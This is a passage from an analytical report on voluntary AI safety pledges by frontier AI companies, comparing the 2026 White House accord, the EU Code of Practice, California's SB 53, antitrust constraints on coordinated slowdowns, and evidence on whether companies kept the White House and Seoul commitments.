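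The promise to designate a board committee is probably the most specific. It scores two on the five-point test because it names an action and, by referring to frontier models, the systems covered. The accord included no dates or penalties when the companies signed it. The promise to remedy any problems doesn't count as a trigger because it names no particular response. A company could pause a dangerous model or add another warning to its instructions, and call either a remedy. The best promise in each of the Washington, Seoul, Chinese and New Delhi texts scores at least three.

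Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang for their own companies. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch on 29 September without signing, as did leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the data company Palantir. Hindustan Times lists them but does not explain why they didn't sign. Microsoft and Amazon may have found the text too strict, but they could equally have found it too weak or not had time to consult their boards. If they were the two most reluctant companies, their absence should have allowed the other six to agree on something more demanding, but the text was still loose.

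Zuckerberg told reporters that he wanted "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Such an accord has to suit its least willing signatory, and vaguer wording makes it easier for people with opposite hopes to sign. Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the result as a start, whereas David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled and credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Basu (2026) set Amodei's and Sacks's reactions side by side in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

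### What survived from Amodei's plan

The table compares what Amodei asked for on 12 September with what the companies signed on 29 September.

| Amodei's essay | 2026 accord |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at every frontier company | An independent external auditor or evaluator at each company |
| Ongoing access like an employee's | No terms of access |
| Evaluators check safety practices and commitments | Auditors assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
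| Evaluators report incidents | Auditors report to a committee of the company's own board |
| Evaluators help assess training processes as well as finished models | The company's own controls cover training and deployment; auditors check the controls |
| Governments require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment | Laws "may make sense" over time |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to establish standards |
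| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | None |
| Government support for coordination that antitrust law might forbid | None |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | None |

The accord also includes measures that Amodei did not list among his steps, such as the board committee and the internal team that checks the controls. Both fit Zuckerberg's view that each company should look after its own safety.

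The signatories wrote most about auditing, which they accepted in principle, though they differed over how far it should go. Three of the four layers are about someone checking the controls. The signatories wrote nothing about the pace of development, where they disagreed most. Based on coalition research, we would expect them to have written more about pace than about auditing, since pace clearly mattered to all six companies and divided them.

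The clause on standards is a partial exception. *Let's Just Agree to Disagree* (Bowler, Bräuninger and colleagues, 2016) describes how coalition parties that disagree can either settle a policy in detail at the start or write down a procedure for settling disputes later. The six companies also postponed deciding what the standards should be, by agreeing to meet regularly. But a coalition's procedure is supposed to end in a decision, whereas the companies did not say how they would decide anything or what would happen if they failed to. Even so, the clause was a concession by Zuckerberg, who two weeks earlier had seen no need for the industry to coordinate.

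### Was disagreement really the reason?

The absence of a slowdown is weaker evidence for the least-willing-signatory explanation than it first appears, because President Trump didn't want one. Business Standard reported that he had rejected calls to slow down, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China. Even if all six companies had asked for speed limits, he might have refused to announce them. Officials reportedly helped with the text, so they could have kept such limits out.

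Antitrust law is another possible explanation. An agreement among competitors to slow development can look much like a cartel restricting supply. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages developers from working together on safety, and that the problem is most serious for a coordinated pause. On the day Zuckerberg posted his objections, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. The Commission helps enforce antitrust law, so a company's lawyers would have taken note of his remark.

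The weakening of the promise on evaluators is better evidence. Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle here, because each company would be opening its own offices to inspectors, not restricting its sales. Trump's objection to losing ground to China doesn't obviously apply. Amodei and Altman had both promised evaluators access like an employee's, so at least two signatories were willing to accept a stronger promise than the one in the text. Zuckerberg had said only that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas, and the accord's promise is about as strong as that.

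However, Meta may not have been the only company holding back, since Hassabis had reservations about the details and neither Musk's post nor Huang's remarks mentioned evaluators. The executives also had only about a week between the state dinner and the lunch. Nobody can settle in that time, and on one page, how much an auditor will see at six companies with different security rules. Haste could therefore have produced similar wording even without disagreement, although it doesn't explain why the draft began from Zuckerberg's position.

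The earlier pledges support the explanation only in part. Eight companies gave no date for moving to new encryption, and three days later two of them gave one for their own move. But in Seoul a much larger and more varied group accepted a deadline. Gilligan's argument can account for both. A shared date for converting every system puts the same demand on companies whose systems differ greatly, while a shared date for publishing a framework lets each company decide what its framework will require. The accord also lets each company decide how strict the controls will be. But unlike the Seoul signatories, the six companies did not promise to publish the levels they chose, so outsiders can't tell a company at level 2 from one at level 9.

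### Why companies can leave out what cabinets have to settle

Parties in a coalition government have to pass a budget together every year, so if they left taxes out of their coalition agreement, the dispute would return within months and could bring down the government. AI companies have no shared budget or parliament that would force a joint decision. When they leave the pace of development out of a pledge, each continues at its own pace, which is what opponents of a slowdown want.

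Suppose that being in government is worth 50 points to a political party, and that signing a pledge is worth 5 points in goodwill to a company. A disputed clause would take 20 points from either one. The party accepts the clause because it still gains 30. The company would lose 15 overall, so it refuses, and the other companies have to drop the clause or sign without that company. The company would accept the clause only if signing were worth more than 20 points, or if staying out did it enough harm to make up the difference. Nobody has reported that Microsoft or Amazon suffered any harm from not signing.

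Political parties can also trade concessions, with each giving way where it cares less. The greens, for example, can accept lower business taxes in return for fewer motorways. A pledge on AI safety covers a much narrower range of subjects, which leaves less to exchange. Competitors would run into antitrust law if they widened the bargain to prices or customers. Slowing Anthropic down was the most useful concession Amodei could offer Zuckerberg, but it was part of what Zuckerberg had rejected.

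Even so, AI companies share one of the motives that lead coalition parties to write detailed agreements, which is to control what a partner does in its ministries. To Amodei, a rival's laboratory is rather like a ministry held by another party. What happens there affects him, he can't see inside, and a written commitment with resident inspectors would limit what the rival can do. Zuckerberg is more like a party that already has the ministry it wants. He controls Meta's development and showed no interest in controlling anyone else's, so a detailed text would have brought him little except restrictions. Only Amodei's side wanted the text as a means of control, and it needed Zuckerberg's side to sign.

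If Amodei had refused to sign, the industry's best-known advocate of a slowdown would have been outside its main safety accord, and he would have given up whatever value there was in Meta and Nvidia promising outside audits. By signing, he got those promises and stayed free to ask for more elsewhere. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credited the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators and outlined a law that would require much of what the accord lacked. Under the law's five principles, companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can improve itself and slow the development of the most capable models. A legislature can impose such rules by majority vote, without Meta's consent.

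A promise that depends on what competitors do might be easier for a reluctant company to accept. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Such a promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals slow down or pause. But each company would need to know whether the others had done so, and the six signatories of the accord agreed to send their auditors' reports to their own boards, not to one another.

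## How does the means of enforcement change what companies will promise?

The 2026 accord sets no penalty for a broken promise, and if an auditor finds one, the company's board doesn't have to tell anyone. A company can therefore promise a lot with little risk. If it expected outside inspectors and heavy fines, it would study every clause before signing and would probably ask the convener to drop some of them.

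### Why high compliance can be misleading

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes this problem in treaties. Other scholars had noticed that states comply with most treaties even though penalties are rare, and had concluded that penalties matter little. Downs and colleagues replied that many of those treaties required little more than the states would have done anyway. They called the size of the change an agreement requires its depth. Members gain more by cheating on a deep agreement, so it needs stronger enforcement. States that can't arrange that enforcement tend to write a shallow agreement and then comply with it.

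Suppose a strict safety promise costs a company 12 to keep, and the penalty for breaking it is 20. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is only 2, so the company breaks the promise. At 80%, the expected penalty is 16, so the company would keep the promise, and will therefore sign only if signing is worth more than 12. The company switches from breaking to keeping the promise at 60%, where the expected penalty equals the cost of keeping it.

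The company can now choose between that promise and a mild one that costs 4 to keep. Signing either is worth 10, and the penalty is 20 in both cases.

| Chance of detection | Strict promise | Mild promise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Signs and breaks it, gaining 8 | Signs and breaks it, gaining 8 |
| 40% | Signs and breaks it, gaining 2 | Signs and keeps it, gaining 6 |
| 80% | Does not sign, because it would lose 2 | Signs and keeps it, gaining 6 |

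With better checking, the company moves from promises it ignores to a mild promise it keeps. The share of promises kept rises from zero to 100%, but the company spends only 4 on safety instead of the 12 the strict promise requires. To get the strict promise kept, a convener has to make signing it worth more than 12 to the company. If the mild promise is still on offer, signing the strict one has to be worth more than 18, because the company could gain 6 by choosing the mild one.

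Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) added legal form to this trade-off. Negotiators decide at the same time whether to make an agreement binding, how much it should demand, and how to monitor it. He argued that governments often accept weaker demands or weaker monitoring to get a binding treaty. A non-binding pledge could therefore demand more. One example may be the promise in the Seoul commitments to halt a model that no safeguard can make safe, which some signatories would probably have refused as a legal duty.

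Some recent texts make bold commitments without enforcement. Six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, have backed a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. Google and Meta have not signed it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies commit to allowing some independent tests of their models and to shutting systems down when things go wrong, but that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this.

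The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 range even more widely. One principle is that people must make any decision to kill or convict someone, and another passage calls for international red lines on biological weapons and on AI that copies itself. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that the principles have no enforcement or reporting requirement, and that no company formally signed them. The foundation behind them never meant them as a system of regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Companies can easily accept strong wording on those terms, so it is poor evidence of a deep commitment unless a company would face consequences for ignoring the pledge.

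### What Responsible Care did without penalties

Barnett and King found that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme helped to protect companies' share prices, but this does not show whether it changed what happened inside the factories. In the programme's first decade, the trade association required members to follow codes of practice but did not require outside certification and had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored the codes.

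*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the US government's register of toxic releases to follow more than 3,000 factories from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with what a factory of its size and industry would normally release. Companies with higher emissions for their industry were more likely to join the programme. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some estimates they improved more slowly.

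Companies that join because they have a pollution problem may also differ from non-members in other ways, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Plants in the sample cut their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of normal progress. One possible reason is that the programme's good reputation reduced outside pressure on members to clean up.

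The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. The programme and the lack of sanctions were the same, so the difference probably lies in what happens to a company that fails. An explosion destroys equipment, injures workers and makes the news. A rise in emissions appeared in a public register, but few people looked at it and it did the company little harm. If AI developers behave similarly, they should be better at keeping promises to prevent conspicuous failures than promises about how they run their laboratories.

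Penalties can also affect who joins. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared Responsible Care with the programmes of three other trade associations, which represented chemical distributors, textile makers, and forestry and paper companies. Responsible Care attracted the more polluting companies in its industry. The forestry association, which had expelled members for failing to comply, avoided that problem. Four programmes in four industries are too few to prove that expulsion kept such companies out, but the result matches the prediction of Spence's signalling model that companies that don't intend to comply will stay away if members are penalised for cheating. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the 2026 accord has a procedure for expelling a signatory.

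The chemical association made outside certification compulsory in the mid-2000s, after the years these studies cover. The 2026 accord includes auditors from the start, so early Responsible Care is an imperfect comparison. Auditors who report only to a company's board can help a company that wants to do better, but they do much less to deter one that doesn't.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

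The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Any company that sells such models in the EU has to obey the AI Act whether or not it signs the Code, but signing gives it an accepted way to show compliance. The European Commission told signatories to expect less paperwork, because it would focus on whether they followed the Code. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and the Act lets the Commission impose these fines from August 2026.

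Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, which includes some very precise promises. For example, a signatory that learns of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model has to send the Commission's AI Office a first report within five days. If the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, the deadline is two days. These promises score five on the five-point test because each includes an action, the systems covered, a deadline, a trigger and a proof (the report the regulator receives). No promise in the joint pledges scores more than four.

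The Code asked for more than the simplest version of the trade-off predicts for a text backed by such large fines, because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the law. In the worked example, a company that stayed out paid nothing. Suppose instead that the law requires the company to do safety work costing 12 whether or not it signs, that proving this in its own way costs another 3, and that following the Code lowers the cost of proof to 1. The company signs to save 2, however strict the promise is. With an ordinary joint pledge, goodwill is the only benefit of signing.

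Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. If he was right about its scope, Meta could avoid some obligations by following the Act alone. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright chapter an overreach and said other parts would harm innovation. It must still comply with the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but has to show this by other means.

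Meta had earlier signed the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments, neither of which carried fines. Fourteen months after Meta rejected the Code, its chief executive reportedly drafted the 2026 accord, which carries no fines either. This pattern suggests that Meta objects to enforcement, but the Code also covered copyright, which could be expensive for Meta because authors were suing it over its training data. xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter, with the same regulator and the same fines, so enforcement did not deter it from making a safety promise. Meta could also have signed only that chapter, and its decision not to suggests that copyright wasn't its only objection.

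### Making companies liable for their own frameworks

California's Senate Bill 53 creates liability in another way. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover certain subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, but each company chooses its own thresholds. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's models.

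A company that writes its own rules and then becomes liable for breaking them has a reason to write weaker ones. Promising to "consider appropriate measures" creates much less of a legal duty than promising to "stop training if the model can do X." A company that expects to break a promise can also revise its framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

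The size of the penalty matters as well. For a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $3 billion, while California's is $1 million per violation. If a promise costs $12 million to keep, a $1 million penalty alone won't persuade a company to keep it, even if detection is certain. A court could count many violations, and publicity might hurt more than the penalty. But the penalty alone would probably affect mainly promises that are cheap to keep.

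The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines neared. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. Those are the elements a court would find easiest to enforce. However, a company may leave out a threshold because nobody yet knows the right number, and the institute, which campaigns on AI risk, applies demanding standards.

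Developers may also become liable for public promises under laws that weren't written for AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over how they contain their models and what they disclose, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion blog. A company that publicly claims to monitor its models but doesn't could be accused of deception, whether it made the claim in its own framework or in a joint pledge. The more seriously companies take this risk, the more they will want words such as "should" in a joint text. The accord uses "should" throughout, according to AI Central.

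### A regulator run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to build an enforcement body of their own. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in July 2026, calling for the industry to fund an organisation that would test frontier models before release. As TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes it, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become a condition of selling a model in the United States. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the proposal. Dario Amodei agreed with its direction but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

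Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

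The companies have tentatively named their planned standards body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The only report that it has launched came from a news aggregator in early October, so it is safest to treat the authority as a plan. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. But Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

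Under the 2026 accord, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so a company that wants an easy audit can look for a lenient one. An authority that certifies auditors could fix this weakness by narrowing the choice. But the same companies would fund the authority, so it would need enough independence to reject an auditor that one of its main funders preferred.

The comparison with FINRA overstates the power of a body without government backing. American law requires nearly every stockbroker who deals with the public to belong to FINRA, and a broker whom FINRA expels generally can't stay in that business. FINRA can also fine its members, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises its rules and hears appeals. An AI developer that lost its membership in a purely private authority could keep selling its models. In the worked example, the penalty of 20 would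 therefore fall close to zero unless large customers, insurers or government buyers refused to deal with non-members.

If buyers did insist on membership, the authority would have a real sanction, but its critics would also have a stronger case. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. A small developer could lose its customers because of a rule that its largest competitors wrote, which would worry antitrust courts too. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled against the exchange after its members cut off a rival dealer's phone lines without a hearing or an explanation. The government supervision that the three companies failed to get would have helped with both this problem and enforcement.

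### Which promises antitrust law may deter

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A joint slowdown of AI development could count as a restriction of output.

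*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses four ways developers could pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett designed all four.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when a signatory's model fails | Considerable; a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
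| All use the same auditor, and each pauses when its own or a rival's model fails | Still a risk, but independent and objective tests make a defence easier |
| A law requires the pause | None |

The contract and the shared auditor would best assure a careful company about its rivals, but they also carry the most legal risk. That may help explain why the promise to halt in the Seoul commitments applies regardless of what a signatory's competitors do. Linking the signatories' promises would have moved the commitments closer to the riskier designs in the table.

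Safety is a weak defence for an agreement that a court regards as a restriction on competition. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition harmed safety, because the law assumes that competition is good and leaves exceptions to Congress. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the form of an agreement will probably matter a great deal. A court would view a plan to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a plan to slow capabilities together.

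Other joint promises carry much less antitrust risk. In 2014, the FTC and the Department of Justice said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the same reasoning could cover reports of model vulnerabilities, misuse and safety incidents. It treats discussions of release dates, training budgets and the pace of innovation as riskier. The encryption statement from OpenAI and Anthropic includes none of these riskier subjects. The companies promise to move their own systems to stronger encryption, which doesn't restrict what anyone sells.

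The legal risk became more concrete while the companies were arguing about a slowdown. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, named in the suit as SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that customers will get less for their money as a result. Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly supported it. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They argue in their complaint that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

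The plaintiffs may struggle to prove there was an agreement. Felstead notes that courts don't treat tacit coordination as a violation, and three executives praising an essay on the same day falls well short of a contract. But successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, and these plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. The suit names all four companies whose leaders had supported slowing down, but not Meta or Nvidia. So when the six companies signed the accord eleven days later, those most likely to want a clause on pace also had the strongest legal reason to leave it out.

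Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Officials have shown little enthusiasm. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing rules could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any developer that had a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

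Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not publish the number of responses, so this is more a collection of opinions than a survey. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

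Guidance would reduce some of the uncertainty. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. But the letter doesn't bind a court or stop subscribers from suing. The same limit applies to the accord's clause under which the six companies will meet regularly to set standards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that this clause could be the most important part of the accord if it works as the waiver Amodei had asked for. The clause may well make federal agencies reluctant to bring a case over those meetings. But it can't change the Sherman Act, and the accord doesn't mention an agreement on pace, so a company that agreed to one at such a meeting would still be taking a considerable risk.

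Companies can also use antitrust law as an excuse for leaving promises out of a joint pledge. The law allows a pledge to require each company to publish its auditor's findings, give evaluators reasonable access, or set a date for either, so it doesn't explain why a pledge lacks promises of that kind.

### The accord before and after 3 December

The accord that the six companies signed on 29 September is 308 words long. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading position on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). The accord's most specific promise, to designate a board committee, scored two on the five-point test, and nothing in the text has a date.

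On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set dates for some of the steps. Reuters reported the details from a White House statement.

| Promise | Deadline | Score | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | 4 | A trigger |
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 | 3 | Proof and a trigger |
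| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | 3 | Proof and a trigger |
| "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | 2 | A firm date, proof and a trigger |

The announcement gets a point for proof because anyone can check whether a company has made it. Hiring an auditor doesn't, because the White House did not say that companies must name the auditor or show anyone the contract. The board meeting gets no point for its date, because a company that promises only to aim to meet by 31 January doesn't break that promise if it meets in March.

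The accord's best score therefore rose from two to four, level with the Seoul commitments, in just over two months. Enforcement changed much less. There is still no penalty, and the auditors still report to the companies' own boards. But the White House called the signatories back and gave them dates, which it did not do in its 2023 text, and it can do so again. An executive who has to tell officials and five competitors in February that his company has no auditor will be embarrassed, and that may be enough to enforce a promise that is easy to keep.

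The dated promises do seem easy to keep. According to AI Central, every frontier developer already has safety teams and board oversight of AI, and commissions outside evaluations. If so, most of the signatories can meet the December deadline by giving existing staff new titles and signing a contract with an evaluator they already use. All six may well comply on time, but by the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, that would be weak evidence that the accord had changed how they work.

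The minimum standards could require more. Reuters' report leaves open whether all six companies will adopt the same standards or each will write its own. A shared minimum would be the first limit in the accord that a reluctant company could not set for itself. If each company instead wrote its own private standards, outsiders would have no way to compare them. Auditors will have to work quickly either way because, according to Robinson, only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next. A three-month audit could describe a model the company has already replaced.

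The accord's reporting line to the board might also have unstated legal consequences. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings about the business. A critical audit report in the committee's files would be evidence that the directors had received such a warning. But these suits rarely succeed, and shareholders would first have to find out what the auditor had written.

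## Which promises have been kept?

The dated promises in the 2026 accord, the New Delhi commitments and the Anthropic and OpenAI statement aren't due yet, and the cyber-defence letter has no deadline. A government think tank asked the signatories of China's pledge to describe their progress, but for its own purposes. That leaves the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Munich accord on elections. Outsiders have checked the signatories of all three, company by company.

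### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang and colleagues made the most complete check, which covered the White House commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the text. One question was whether a company brings in outsiders to attack its models, and another was whether it limits access to model weights to staff who need it. They looked for answers only in documents that the sixteen signatories had themselves published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and the whole group settled their disagreements.

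The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations, but they would have agreed on 50% if each had said yes at random half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%) and Apple lowest (13%), although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. All sixteen companies published what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers considered it too narrow because it focused on what AI can do and not on its limits or effects. They were more lenient about child protection, giving Meta the point for working with two child-protection groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual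 exploitation. Because the promises are loosely worded, a company's score depends partly on how strictly the researchers interpret them.

Some points also required no extra work. Companies whose main models produce no images or sound got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

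### What a zero means

Of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their practices. A company could therefore keep the other seven, tell nobody, and score zero on them. The study measures what companies disclosed, which may be very different from what they did.

This matters most for the security of model weights, where scores were lowest. In their summary, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% and say that eleven companies scored zero, but in their detailed results the average is 23% and ten companies scored zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks by default in the detailed results because, as far as the researchers knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. Changing its score to zero produces the summary's figures.

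Both figures probably understate how well companies protect their weights, because developers have good reasons not to disclose their security measures. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness could weaken security, but point out that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three questions about weights, so the others could probably disclose more without making theft easier.

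A zero for bug bounties is more informative, because few outsiders will look for flaws if they haven't heard of the scheme. Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on this promise, and the average score was 34%. Salesforce cited its bounty programme as evidence that it was keeping its promise, but it got no credit because it did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

Asking companies directly gets around some of the secrecy, but their replies are no easier to verify than the claims on their websites. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done and heard back from six. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information and on reporting by companies or outsiders.

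### Do companies keep precise promises more often?

If precise wording makes a promise harder to ignore, companies should score higher on the more precise White House promises. For each of the eight promises, the table shows how its firmest wording scores on the five-point specificity test, next to the average company score in the study.

| Promise | Specificity (out of 5) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
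| Report publicly on new models | 3 | 64% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 3 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated images and sound | 2 | 92% |
| Share information about risks | 2 | 53% |
| Red-team models before major releases | 2 | 35% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 2 | 23% |
| Research societal risks | 1 | 55% |
| Develop AI for society's greatest challenges | 1 | 35% |

All eight promises get a point for the systems they cover, and none gets a point for a date or a trigger. The scores therefore differ only on whether the text names an action and whether an outsider could see that a company had done it.

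The scores have almost no relationship with the averages, which are 49% for promises that score three, 51% for those that score two and 45% for those that score one. The correlation is 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rises to 0.23 if bug bounties lose their point for proof, which is debatable. They get the point because companies normally advertise them, but a company can also run one by invitation only, as Anthropic did. With only eight promises, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

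More promises of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, because vague promises are easier to satisfy. Almost any privacy project counts as "advancing privacy", whereas a company either has a bounty programme for its AI or doesn't. More precise wording could therefore improve companies' behaviour while lowering their scores. The eight promises also differ in cost and in how much the companies already wanted to do them. The 92% average for labelling images and sound is partly due to the free points for companies that don't make such content, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. Six of those eight sit on the steering committee of the industry group that sets the labelling standard, so they had their own reasons to do it.

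### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework scores four on the same test. Its deadline was the summit that opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F, and its best grade was a B− for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, summarises the same results as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short.

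METR asked only whether a company had published a framework, which takes less judgement than grading one. All twelve companies that had published one by late 2025 were signatories. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also accounts for the other eight signatories. The table also shows whether each company published its framework before or after signing.

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
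|---|---|
| Published a framework before signing | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, OpenAI |
| Published a framework after signing | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Published neither | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised how it already governed AI, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

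The two counts differ because The Midas Project also judged the contents. It included Meta and xAI among its ten failures, while METR listed both as having published a document. An earlier version of METR's list marked xAI's document as a draft. It was easy to confirm that xAI had published it, but people can disagree about whether a draft keeps the promise.

The deadline mattered, but few companies that missed it published a framework later. METR (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, and the number was the same in December. In June 2026, almost sixteen months after the summit, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its index covers only nine companies, so it doesn't show whether the four other companies in the last row of the table have published anything since.

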